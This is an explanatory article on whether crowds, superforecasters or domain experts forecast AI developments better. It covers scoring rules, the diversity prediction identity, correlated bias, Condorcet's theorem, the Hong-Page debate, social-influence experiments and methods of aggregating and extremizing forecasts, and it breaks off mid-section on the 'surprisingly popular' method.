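# Crowds and experts as forecasters of artificial intelligence

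## Crowds, experts and how their forecasts are scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) can come from crowds or from specialists in the subject. A crowd forecast combines many people's separate predictions into a single number, usually their mean or median (the middle answer when all are put in order). Researchers have compared crowds with specialists on elections, geopolitics and disease outbreaks. The comparison is harder for AI because its specialists disagree among themselves and many of the questions people care about most will stay open for decades.

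Crowds and experts often disagree. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives medians of 62% for AI experts, 70% for superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments) and 35% for the public. A few weeks earlier, the same three groups had estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median estimates are 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

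On both questions, the generalists' forecasts differed more from the public's than the AI experts' forecasts did, so opinion does not divide neatly between specialists and everyone else.

### Galton's ox

The idea that a crowd can rival a specialist goes back to a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible entry cards and ranked the other 787 guesses. Galton (1907) reported in *Vox Populi* that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox's dressed weight was 1,198, an error of 0.8%.

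Both figures contain copying errors. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) checked Galton's worksheets and found a median of 1,208 pounds and a true weight of 1,197. The mean guess was also 1,197. Individual competitors did much worse, with about half guessing below 1,162 or above 1,236 pounds.

Galton had compared the competitors with ordinary voters, and a reader of *Nature* objected within weeks. *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* (Perry-Coste, 1907) argues that most people who enter such contests are butchers, farmers or others in the cattle trade, who compete often and learn from their mistakes. Galton replied that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts, and that the wildest guesses seemed to come from amateurs. But he admitted that he had no facts to test this, and suggested that future cards include a line for the competitor's occupation.

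### Who is in the crowd, and who is an expert

Perry-Coste's objection applies just as well to crowds that forecast AI. Four quite different groups go by that name.

Researchers recruit a public sample without regard to people's knowledge or forecasting record. For *ForecastBench* (2024), a test that compares AI models' forecasts with people's, researchers recruited 500 members of the public through the survey platform Prolific and Facebook advertisements. Each took an hour-long survey of 20 random questions from a pool of 200. The researchers also recruited 39 superforecasters, who had nine days and, from about halfway through, could read and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons. The public gave roughly 50 answers per question and the superforecasters about eight. A gap between the two groups' scores therefore reflects time and discussion as well as talent.

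Volunteers on online forecasting sites such as Metaculus pick the questions that interest them and revise their answers as news comes in. Nobody screens them for expertise, though many have long forecasting records and some work in AI.

Traders in prediction markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives the standard interpretation of prices, in which a contract that pays $1 and trades at $0.60 implies a 60% chance of the event. Traders who stake more money move the price further, so a market does not give each person equal weight, as Galton did. The paper also describes experiments that randomly assigned forecasters to markets or to polls, in which people state probabilities and update them. The best polls, with the best methods of combining answers, often matched or outperformed the markets.

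Superforecasters are the odd group out, since organisers select them for measured accuracy. A result about them says little about crowds in general.

The term "expert" is also unclear. On the arrival of human-level AI, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that there are only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses". One group is machine-learning researchers, who build and test the systems. The survey *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) offers an argument for trusting them: single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in computer hardware, solar energy and several AI tasks has been remarkably regular, and researchers could use that regularity to make forecasts. This argument supports their forecasts of test results better than their forecasts of unemployment.

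Staff at AI companies may have used models that the public has not seen, but they have money and reputation at stake. Economists know how technologies spread through firms but may not know what the next model will do. Policy researchers study how governments are likely to respond. Safety researchers study how AI systems fail or escape control, and many of them probably chose that work because they already thought the danger was serious, which makes their average unreliable as a neutral estimate of it. LEAP's expert group includes computer scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Its "median expert" therefore depends partly on the mix of professions, and much of the panel may be forecasting outside its field on a question such as the size of cybercrime losses.

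### What it means for a crowd to beat the experts

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), written for the research consultancy Arb, distinguishes three claims about superforecasters that are often confused: that they beat the public, that they beat simple statistical models, and that they beat experts. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. According to the paper, most of the serious interest comes from the claim about experts.

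Even that claim has three versions, because a researcher can compare the score of the crowd's combined forecast with one expert's score, the average of many experts' individual scores, or the score of the experts' combined forecast.

Beating one expert proves little, because the result depends heavily on which expert is chosen. At Plymouth one competitor guessed 1,197 pounds, exactly the crowd's mean, but nobody could have picked that person out beforehand.

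Comparing a crowd's combined forecast with the average expert's score can make the crowd look more insightful than the experts when its only advantage is averaging. Suppose two butchers guess 1,150 and 1,250 pounds for Galton's ox. They miss by 47 and 53 pounds, an average of 50. The average of their guesses is 1,200, which misses by only 3 because their errors point in opposite directions and mostly cancel. If a crowd of shopkeepers produces a combined guess that is 20 pounds off, it easily beats the average butcher's score but does much worse than the butchers' combined guess.

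The only way to test whether the crowd or the experts know more is to compare the two groups' combined forecasts. Both groups should answer the same questions at the same time, and ideally be similar in size. Galton's cards from the ox-weighing competition don't allow this comparison, because he could not separate the butchers' guesses from the rest.

On the exchange Kalshi, traders bet on the next day's high temperature in American cities. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compares five years of their prices with the National Blend of Models, the most accurate single public forecast, which merges the output of many weather models. The market prices were more accurate in six of seven cities. By the end of the first hour of trading, their typical error was about 10% smaller. Both forecasts combine many sources, but traders can read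 the official forecasts, and some of them may be meteorologists. The result favours the market as a method but doesn't show how much of the knowledge came from amateurs.

### Scoring a probability

A guess at a weight is wrong by some number of pounds. A forecast of "70%" needs a different measure, and two are common.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which in this example is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Lower is better for both. In the table, two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer three everyday questions.

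| Question | Outcome | Ana says | Brier | Log | Ben says | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Will the morning train be late? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Will the parcel come by Friday? | No | 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 95% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | 0.54 | | 0.31 | 1.05 |

Ben came closer than Ana on the rain and the train, but his confident mistake about the parcel still leaves him behind on both measures. The more confident a wrong forecast is, the more the two measures differ. Had Ben said 99.9% for the parcel, his Brier score on that question would have risen only from 0.90 to 1.00, while his log score would have gone from 3.00 to 6.91. At 100%, his log score would have been infinite. This may tempt forecasters to err on the side of caution, according to LessWrong's entry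 *scoring rules*. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the log score without the minus sign, so higher is better there.

Under either measure, a forecaster does best on average by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, if someone believes the probability is p and states q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p.

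Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* applies the usual test to a crowd's forecasts about disease. About 20% of the forecasts made at 20% should come true, about 30% of those made at 30%, and so on. The crowd's miscalibration was 0.0043 when the researchers treated each percentage point separately and 0.0015 when they grouped forecasts into five-point bands. Because the result depends on the grouping, figures from different studies are not always comparable.

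Prediction platforms do well on this test overall. In *The knowability of the future*, Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer and colleagues examined about one million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, across twelve subject areas. Events given a p% chance happened about p% of the time. Tabarrok (2026) welcomed the finding in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, but the abstract he quotes adds that forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas, so the overall result may not hold for questions about AI.

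Well-calibrated forecasts can also be nearly useless. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, imagines a market that gives every team in a sports league a 50% chance in every game. Half the teams that play do win, so the market is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone predict which team will win. Its Brier score is 0.25. A market that gave one team a 100% chance in each game and was wrong in 1% of games would be slightly worse calibrated but have a much better Brier score of 0.01.

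### Resolution and baselines

These scores can be calculated only after the question resolves, meaning that someone settles it by a rule stated in advance. The wording of that rule can affect the score more than the forecaster's understanding of events. In the same 2026 survey as the harm question, LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models had already been released, so the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order did not count. A forecaster who had correctly expected a government to intervene that summer would have received no credit for it.

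The question about a major AI harm by 2050 may not resolve for another 24 years. If the event happens, the superforecasters' 70% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.09 and the public's 35% will earn 0.42. If it does not, the scores will be 0.49 and 0.12. Since either group could score better on a single question, a fair comparison needs many resolved questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared them with Polymarket's prices on 16 US Senate races the day before the November 2026 election. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) gives average Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, where lower is better. These scores assume that the Democrat won Alaska, which was still undecided, and a Republican win there would widen the gap. Sixteen races may be too few to show which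 forecaster is better. About two-fifths of the difference comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner 52% and the market gave 43%. Senate races also tend to swing together, so they are weaker evidence than 16 unrelated questions. Both sides were crowds, so the comparison provides no evidence about experts.

A score also needs a baseline, which is a simple rule anyone could have followed. On yes-or-no questions, the crudest baseline is to forecast 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Ana beat that with 0.18, but Ben did not with 0.31. Even skilled forecasters can fail to beat harder baselines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individual forecasters outperformed the public but not simple algorithms.

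Forecasts of quantities are usually compared with two baselines, a no-change forecast and trend extrapolation, which continues the recent rate of change. For example, victims of cybercrime reported losses of $10.3 billion to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. A no-change forecast for 2031 would be $21 billion, while growth at the 2022–2025 rate would bring losses to about $87 billion. LEAP's median expert expects $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, so even the forecast for rapid progress implies slower growth in losses than in 2022–2025.

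## Why averages beat individuals, and when they do not

The two imaginary butchers missed the ox's weight by 47 and 53 pounds, but the average of their guesses missed by only 3. The average did better because, for any set of estimates, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean.

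### The diversity identity

Write t for the truth, x for one person's estimate and m for the mean of all the estimates. Each person's error has two parts, the gap between the estimate and the mean and the gap between the mean and the truth:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average over everyone in the group. The middle term disappears, because the estimates above the mean exactly balance those below it. Rearranging what is left gives

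(m − t)² = average of (x − t)² − average of (x − m)²

Suppose three people estimate 40, 60 and 90 when the truth is 70. Their mean is 63.3.

| Estimate | Squared distance from the truth | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 900 | 544.4 |
| 60 | 100 | 11.1 |
| 90 | 400 | 711.1 |
| Average | 466.7 | 422.2 |

The mean misses the truth by 6.7, and its squared error is 44.4, which equals 466.7 − 422.2 apart from rounding. The social scientist Scott Page named this identity the "diversity prediction theorem". Becker (2018) notes in the doctoral thesis *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that the identity holds even if group members have influenced one another.

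Averaging also reduces error when the forecasts are probabilities. If three forecasters give an event 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.117. Subtracting the variance of their forecasts, 0.027, gives 0.09, which is the score of the mean forecast of 70%. Whenever members disagree, their mean forecast has a better Brier score than the average member, so beating the average expert proves little.

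The identity doesn't guarantee that the mean beats most members. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked students in Zurich how many assaults the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The answer was 9,272. The median guess was 4,000, but a few enormous guesses pulled the mean up to 135,051. Across six such questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's guess in only 21.3% of cases. The identity still held, because those few enormous errors also dominated the average squared error. The geometric mean was closer in 77.1% of cases. It averages the logarithms of the guesses, so a guess ten times too high cancels one ten times too low.

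Even when a crowd does well, some members usually beat it on any one question. The crowd's advantage is clearer over many questions. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, which collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people, found that crowds were generally more consistent than individuals, so they did considerably better when scored on a whole set of questions in one subject.

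By the same identity, adding disagreement improves a group's estimate only if the spread grows by more than the average individual squared error. If a fourth person joins the three above and guesses 200, the spread grows ninefold, but the squared error of the mean rises from 44 to 756.

### Shared bias and correlated errors

The identity describes a group once the truth is known. Predicting how much a larger crowd will help requires a model of how people's errors arise. Suppose that each estimate is the truth plus a shared bias plus a personal error. The shared bias, b, is the amount by which the whole group tends to be too high or too low. The individual scatter, σ, is the typical size (standard deviation) of the personal errors. The correlation, ρ, measures how far two people's personal errors move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. For n people, the expected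 squared error of the mean is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The part after b² is the variance of the mean personal error. It equals the sum of the covariances of all n² pairs of people, divided by n². The n pairs that match a person with themselves contribute σ² each, and the other n(n − 1) pairs contribute ρσ² each. The result is σ²[1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n], which rearranges to the expression above.

Only the term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks as the crowd grows. The table applies the formula to some invented lay people and experts.

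| Who forecasts | Shared bias (b) | Scatter (σ) | Correlation (ρ) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lay person | 10 | 20 | – | 500 |
| 1,000 lay people | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 140 |
| One expert | 2 | 12 | – | 148 |
| Ten experts | 2 | 12 | 0.3 | 57 |

The lay crowd narrowly beats the single expert but loses badly to the panel, even though the experts' errors are more closely correlated. Averaging two of these experts would be enough to beat the crowd, with an expected squared error of about 98. More lay people would not help, because even a million of them would have an expected squared error of 140, with 100 coming from their shared bias and 40 from the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.1, averaging an unlimited crowd reduces the scatter in its members' forecasts only as much as averaging ten people with unrelated errors would.

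Different numbers would reverse the result. If the lay people had no shared bias, their score would fall to 40 and they would beat the panel, though Becker thinks a bias of zero is unlikely in most real settings because people share cognitive biases. At a bias of about 4, the two groups would tie. The mathematics therefore doesn't favour crowds or experts in general, and only data on each group's errors can settle which is better on a given kind of question.

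Shared bias and correlated errors look the same on a single question, but shared bias is easier to correct. A group with a constant bias is wrong in the same direction on question after question, so someone can detect the bias in its past scores and adjust for it. Correlated errors change direction. For example, forecasters who all trust the same mistaken news reports might be too high one month and too low the next.

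### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. His theorem assumes that each voter is more likely than not to choose correctly (competence) and that voters' mistakes are unrelated (independence). Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

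The effect reverses when voters do worse than chance. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2%, so the best jury is a single person. When independent voters differ in ability, the result in a very large group depends mostly on their average ability. If that average is clearly below 50%, the majority will almost certainly be wrong, even if some members are excellent.

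A group that does worse than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions has usually been misled by something its members share. For example, forecasters who think AI is progressing at half its real speed will mostly answer "no" when asked whether a model will pass some test by December, including on tests that models go on to pass.

Independence can fail even when every voter is competent. Suppose everyone reads the same report, which is right 70% of the time, and each voter independently follows it 80% of the time and votes against it otherwise. Each voter is then right 62% of the time, which is better than chance. But the majority of a large group will almost always agree with the report, so adding more voters cannot make the majority right more than 70% of the time.

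### Can diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) make a stronger claim for mixed groups. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, they argue that a randomly chosen team can do better than a team of the best individuals.

Their main evidence is a computer simulation in which 2,000 points on a circle each had a random value between 0 and 100. Simple programs, called agents, searched for high values. Each agent had a list of three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11, and checked the points that many steps ahead. It moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when none of its three checks found one. In a team, the next agent started where the last one had stopped, and the search ended when no agent could improve on the result.

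When the agents could look up to 12 steps ahead, teams of the ten best averaged 92.56 over 50 trials and teams of ten random agents averaged 94.53. The best agents tended to have similar lists and to get stuck in the same places. The random team was more varied and only slightly less able, since in one typical run the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. With teams of 20, the random team's lead fell from about two points to one.

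Hong and Page also prove that, for some team size, a random team beats a team of the best agents chosen from a sufficiently large pool. The theorem assumes that no agent can always find the best solution, that for every other solution at least one agent can improve on it, and that one agent is the best on average.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs an extra assumption that no two solutions have the same value. Even then, it holds only because the pool contains many identical copies of each agent. Thompson illustrates this with six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a team with at least one copy of every agent, and by assumption that team always finds the best solution. Ten thousand rolls will produce well over fifty copies of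 the best agent, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that agent and perform no better than it does alone. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, so the theorem has no bearing on hiring.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputes that diversity explains it. Computer scientists have long known that randomness can improve a search. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

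Defenders have replied to both parts of the critique. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and attributes them to a misunderstanding of how social scientists use mathematics, though it sees value in the discussion of randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation and attributes the dispute partly to unclear measures of diversity.

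*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) removes the clones and the random selection and, with revised assumptions, proves an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity". *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability but finds that the models give no reliable evidence of when. This more moderate view seems the fairest, since small changes to the assumptions can produce either theorem.

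The result concerns problem solving, and forecasting works differently. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefit in problem solving to how people's tools combine. A team searching for a solution can keep its best find and discard the rest, so a weak member does little harm, whereas an average includes every estimate, even the bad ones. According to Becker, as a group grows, its chance of finding the best solution keeps rising, but the error in its average estimate levels off at the bias its members share.

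### When people see one another's estimates

Forecasters often know what others think, and the results of two experiments seem to conflict on whether that makes a crowd less accurate. In both, people estimated facts they were unlikely to know and could then revise their answers.

Lorenz and colleagues divided 144 students into 12 groups of 12. Each student answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime five times each, and earned money for accurate answers. The students saw nobody else's estimates on two questions, their group's average after each round on another two, and everyone's estimates in their group on the last two. They sat in separate cubicles and could not talk.

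Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of the estimates but did not significantly reduce the group's error. It also made the group a worse guide for an outsider, because a range around the middle of the 12 estimates had to take in about one more estimate on each side before it included the truth. Yet the students' confidence rose more when they saw other people's estimates than when they did not.

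Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger experiment online, with 1,360 participants according to Becker's thesis. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. They answered three times and earned up to $2.50 for an exact answer. The researchers placed some of them in networks of 40. In decentralized networks, each person was linked to four others and saw the average of those four people's estimates. In centralized networks, one randomly chosen person was linked to everyone else, and the others saw only that person's answer. A control group revised its answers alone.

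In the decentralized networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the initial answers, with a decrease in 12 of 13 trials. In the control group, individual error fell by only 3% and the mean did not improve significantly. The networks probably improved because people whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, which pulled the others toward the truth.

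The centralized networks showed no reliable improvement overall. The mean's error fell by 43% when the central person's first answer pulled the group in the right direction, and rose when it pulled the other way.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. If the spread falls and the mean's error stays the same, then by the identity, the average individual error must fall. Becker points out that this must have happened in Zurich, and a 2011 reanalysis confirmed that the students did become individually more accurate. The disagreement is about whether the mean also improved. Becker's simulations suggest that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the size he and his colleagues later found. Lorenz and colleagues did see the group's error fall slightly, especially when students saw the average, but they attribute this to their choice of questions. On those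 questions, the averages they displayed were usually too high, while the geometric means they scored were slightly too low, so the feedback happened to push the estimates in the right direction.

Becker and colleagues judged success by whether the average became more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues also considered whether someone consulting the group could still tell how uncertain the answer was. A crowd's average can become more accurate even as its uncertainty becomes harder to judge.

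The effect of social influence also depends on the crowd's initial estimates. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which reproduced earlier experimental results with a mathematical model, concludes that influence does not consistently help or harm a crowd, because the result depends on how accurate and diverse the crowd is at the start. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from four experiments with 2,885 people, including the two above. When a few first guesses were wildly high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others. A randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one of those guesses, so giving the leader extra weight reduces the wild guesses' effect on the mean. When the first guesses were more evenly distributed, equal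 influence worked better.

The most relevant evidence for forecasting is probably a later experiment in Becker's thesis, in which people made financial forecasts. Seeing others' answers made individuals more accurate but did not noticeably change the accuracy of the group's mean, though Becker acknowledges that the effect may have been too small to detect. As in the two earlier experiments, participants saw other people's numbers but not their reasons, so the results may not apply to superforecasters who discuss their arguments.

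### When everyone reads the same charts

AI forecasters can share a bias without seeing one another's forecasts. They may read the same papers, look at the same charts of past progress and make the same assumption about how long the trend will last.

Suppose that such an assumption makes people's dates for some AI milestone three years too late on average. Individual dates vary around that average with a standard deviation of five years, and the correlation between people's errors is 0.2. By the formula, the average of ten forecasts has an expected squared error of 16, equivalent to missing by four years. Averaging a thousand forecasts would reduce the miss to about 3.7 years, while correcting the assumption would reduce it to 2.6 years with only the original ten.

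Close agreement can make a crowd's shared bias harder to see. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people in a biased crowd move toward the most common answers once they see them, so the estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value and look like a consensus. Shared sources can create the same false reassurance. They also weaken the case for extremizing (pushing an averaged probability further from 50%), which relies on forecasters having different evidence.

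Combining forecasts from groups with different habits and sources can help, but only if some groups guess too high and others too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's median dates for AI to master eight-hour software tasks ranged from 2028 among superforecasters to 2037 among the public, so any average of the groups' medians must fall between those years. If the true date is 2032, the groups' errors will partly cancel. If it is 2027, every group's median is too late, and no average can be closer than the superforecasters' 2028.

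## Ways of combining many forecasts into one

Suppose five people put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%. Their mean is 11.2% and their median is 5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 3.2%, and a common adjustment lowers that to 0.1%. The choice of method can therefore change the combined forecast about a hundredfold, even when the individual forecasts stay the same.

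### Mean, median and log-odds

The highest forecasts dominate the mean when most forecasts are low. If the person at 40% moved to 80%, the mean would rise to 19.2% and the median would stay at 5%. Differences among small probabilities hardly affect the mean. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of forecasts of 1% and 10%, whose mean is 5.5%. If the lower forecast falls tenfold to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%.

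Averaging log-odds gives such differences more weight. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is zero at 50% and has no limit in either direction. The analyst converts each forecast to log-odds, takes the mean and converts the result back to a probability. This method gives 3.2% and 1.0% for Adamczewski's two pairs.

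This is an advantage only if the people who give extreme forecasts have good reasons for them. One careless answer of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, whatever everyone else thinks, and if someone else answers 100%, the calculation has no result. An analyst can raise every answer below some floor to that floor, but the choice of floor then strongly affects the combined forecast.

The median avoids these problems because it does not depend on how far the extreme answers lie from the middle. In a small group, though, it can depend heavily on one or two people's answers.

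Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, compared the mean and the median on 80 yes-or-no questions from a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The median's Brier score was about 6% better than the mean's. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, corrected individual forecasts for over- or underconfidence and then averaged the log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging, though some of that gain may come from the correction.

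### Extremizing

Averages of probabilities are often too close to 50%, and Baron and colleagues give two reasons. One is that errors in forecasts near 0% or 100% pull the mean, though not the median, toward the middle. If the evidence justifies 99%, for example, an error can raise a forecast by at most one point but lower it by many, so the mean tends to fall below 99%.

The other reason also applies to the median and to averaged log-odds. Forecasters who know they have seen only part of the evidence sensibly stay closer to 50%. The group has seen more evidence than any one member, so its combined forecast should be more confident than a typical member's.

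Extremizing corrects for this by multiplying the combined forecast's log-odds by a factor a greater than 1. For a combined probability p, the result is

pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

Extremizing by a factor of 2 squares the odds, so a forecast of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) becomes 84.5% (49 to 9). This is right if two forecasters start at 50% and find unrelated clues that each justify 70% alone, because someone with both clues would multiply the odds. If they found the same clue, the right answer would still be 70%, and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident. The right factor therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which can't be determined from their forecasts alone.

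The table shows what doubling the log-odds does to the log score, where lower is better.

| Combined forecast | After doubling | Log score if the event happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% | 0.36 → 0.17 | 1.20 → 1.86 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 2.3 → 4.4 | 0.11 → 0.01 |

Doubling the log odds of a 10% forecast improves its log score slightly if the event doesn't happen and worsens it much more if it does. Doubling therefore improves the average log score only if events given a 10% chance happen less than about 4% of the time. Events given a 70% chance would have to happen more than about 78% of the time.

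A crowd with a shared bias can easily fail that test, because extremizing treats a common mistake as if each forecaster had found separate evidence for it. Extremizing can also go wrong without any bias. If forecasters say 10% only because one in ten such events happens, they have no private evidence to combine, so there is no reason to move the combined forecast further from 50%.

Baron and colleagues looked for the factor that would have given the best Brier score on the 80 tournament questions. For each question, they divided forecasters into two groups by how expert they said they were.

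| Self-rated expertise | Average used | Brier score before | Best factor | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Mean | 0.187 | 2.43 | 0.148 |
| Higher | Median | 0.176 | 1.78 | 0.160 |
| Lower | Mean | 0.196 | 3.08 | 0.139 |
| Lower | Median | 0.184 | 2.34 | 0.153 |

The less expert group needed a larger factor, presumably because its members thought they were missing more of the evidence. It did slightly worse than the more expert group before the adjustment and slightly better afterwards, so the ranking of two crowds can depend on how an analyst combines their answers.

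These gains probably overstate how much extremizing helps. The researchers chose each factor after they knew the outcomes, and they left out a question they considered misleading. The mean forecast on that question was on the wrong side of 50%, so extremizing would have made it worse. In other data they mention, the best factor was below 1 because the original forecasts were too extreme.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, used earlier seasons of the same tournament to set their factors in advance, at 1.5 for teams of ordinary forecasters and 1.32 for teams of superforecasters. The factors may have been smaller because team members could share information.

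*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) derives a log-odds method with only one adjustable number, which limits the risk of overfitting it to past questions. The analyst still has to set that number. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* accepts that extremizing has performed well in practice but objects that it gives the analyst an extra free choice. This choice is especially hard to justify for forecasts of AI in 2040 or 2050, because there are few resolved questions of that kind to learn from.

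### Weights from past accuracy

An analyst can also give more weight to people who have forecast well before. Weighting them by their individual scores can reward people for repeating the consensus. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead measure how much each person contributes to the group's accuracy.

In the earlier example, three forecasters gave an event 50%, 70% and 90%, and their mean of 70% earned a Brier score of 0.09 when it happened. Without the person at 90%, the mean would have been 60% and the score 0.16, so that person improved the group's score by 0.07. The person at 50% made it worse by 0.05. The person at 70% had a respectable individual score but contributed nothing, because the mean would have been 70% anyway. After many questions, the analyst drops people whose average contribution is negative and weights the rest in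 proportion to their average contribution.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events, and it outperformed unweighted averages. According to slides from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in the geopolitical tournament, it also outperformed weighting by individual scores, because it gives more weight to people who know something the crowd does not. It worked best when some forecasters had training or worked in teams.

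The risk analyst Roger Cooke's "classical model" is designed for small panels of experts who estimate quantities. Before the real questions, the experts answer "seed" questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each, they give a low, a middle and a high value, typically with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below it. The analyst scores them on calibration, meaning whether the truth falls between these values as often as it should, and on how narrow their ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, so experts gain little by giving very wide ranges to avoid being wrong. Experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

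Both methods assume that accuracy carries over from the test questions to the real ones. That is plausible for an engineer estimating how often two similar valves fail. It is a much bigger assumption for AI, where an analyst might have to weight forecasts of unemployment in 2045 by how accurately each forecaster predicts next year's test scores.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Weighting forecasters by accuracy requires a record of their past answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that requires only one question. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The method selects the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predicted.

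Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people will get it wrong. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem, because both sides were about equally confident.

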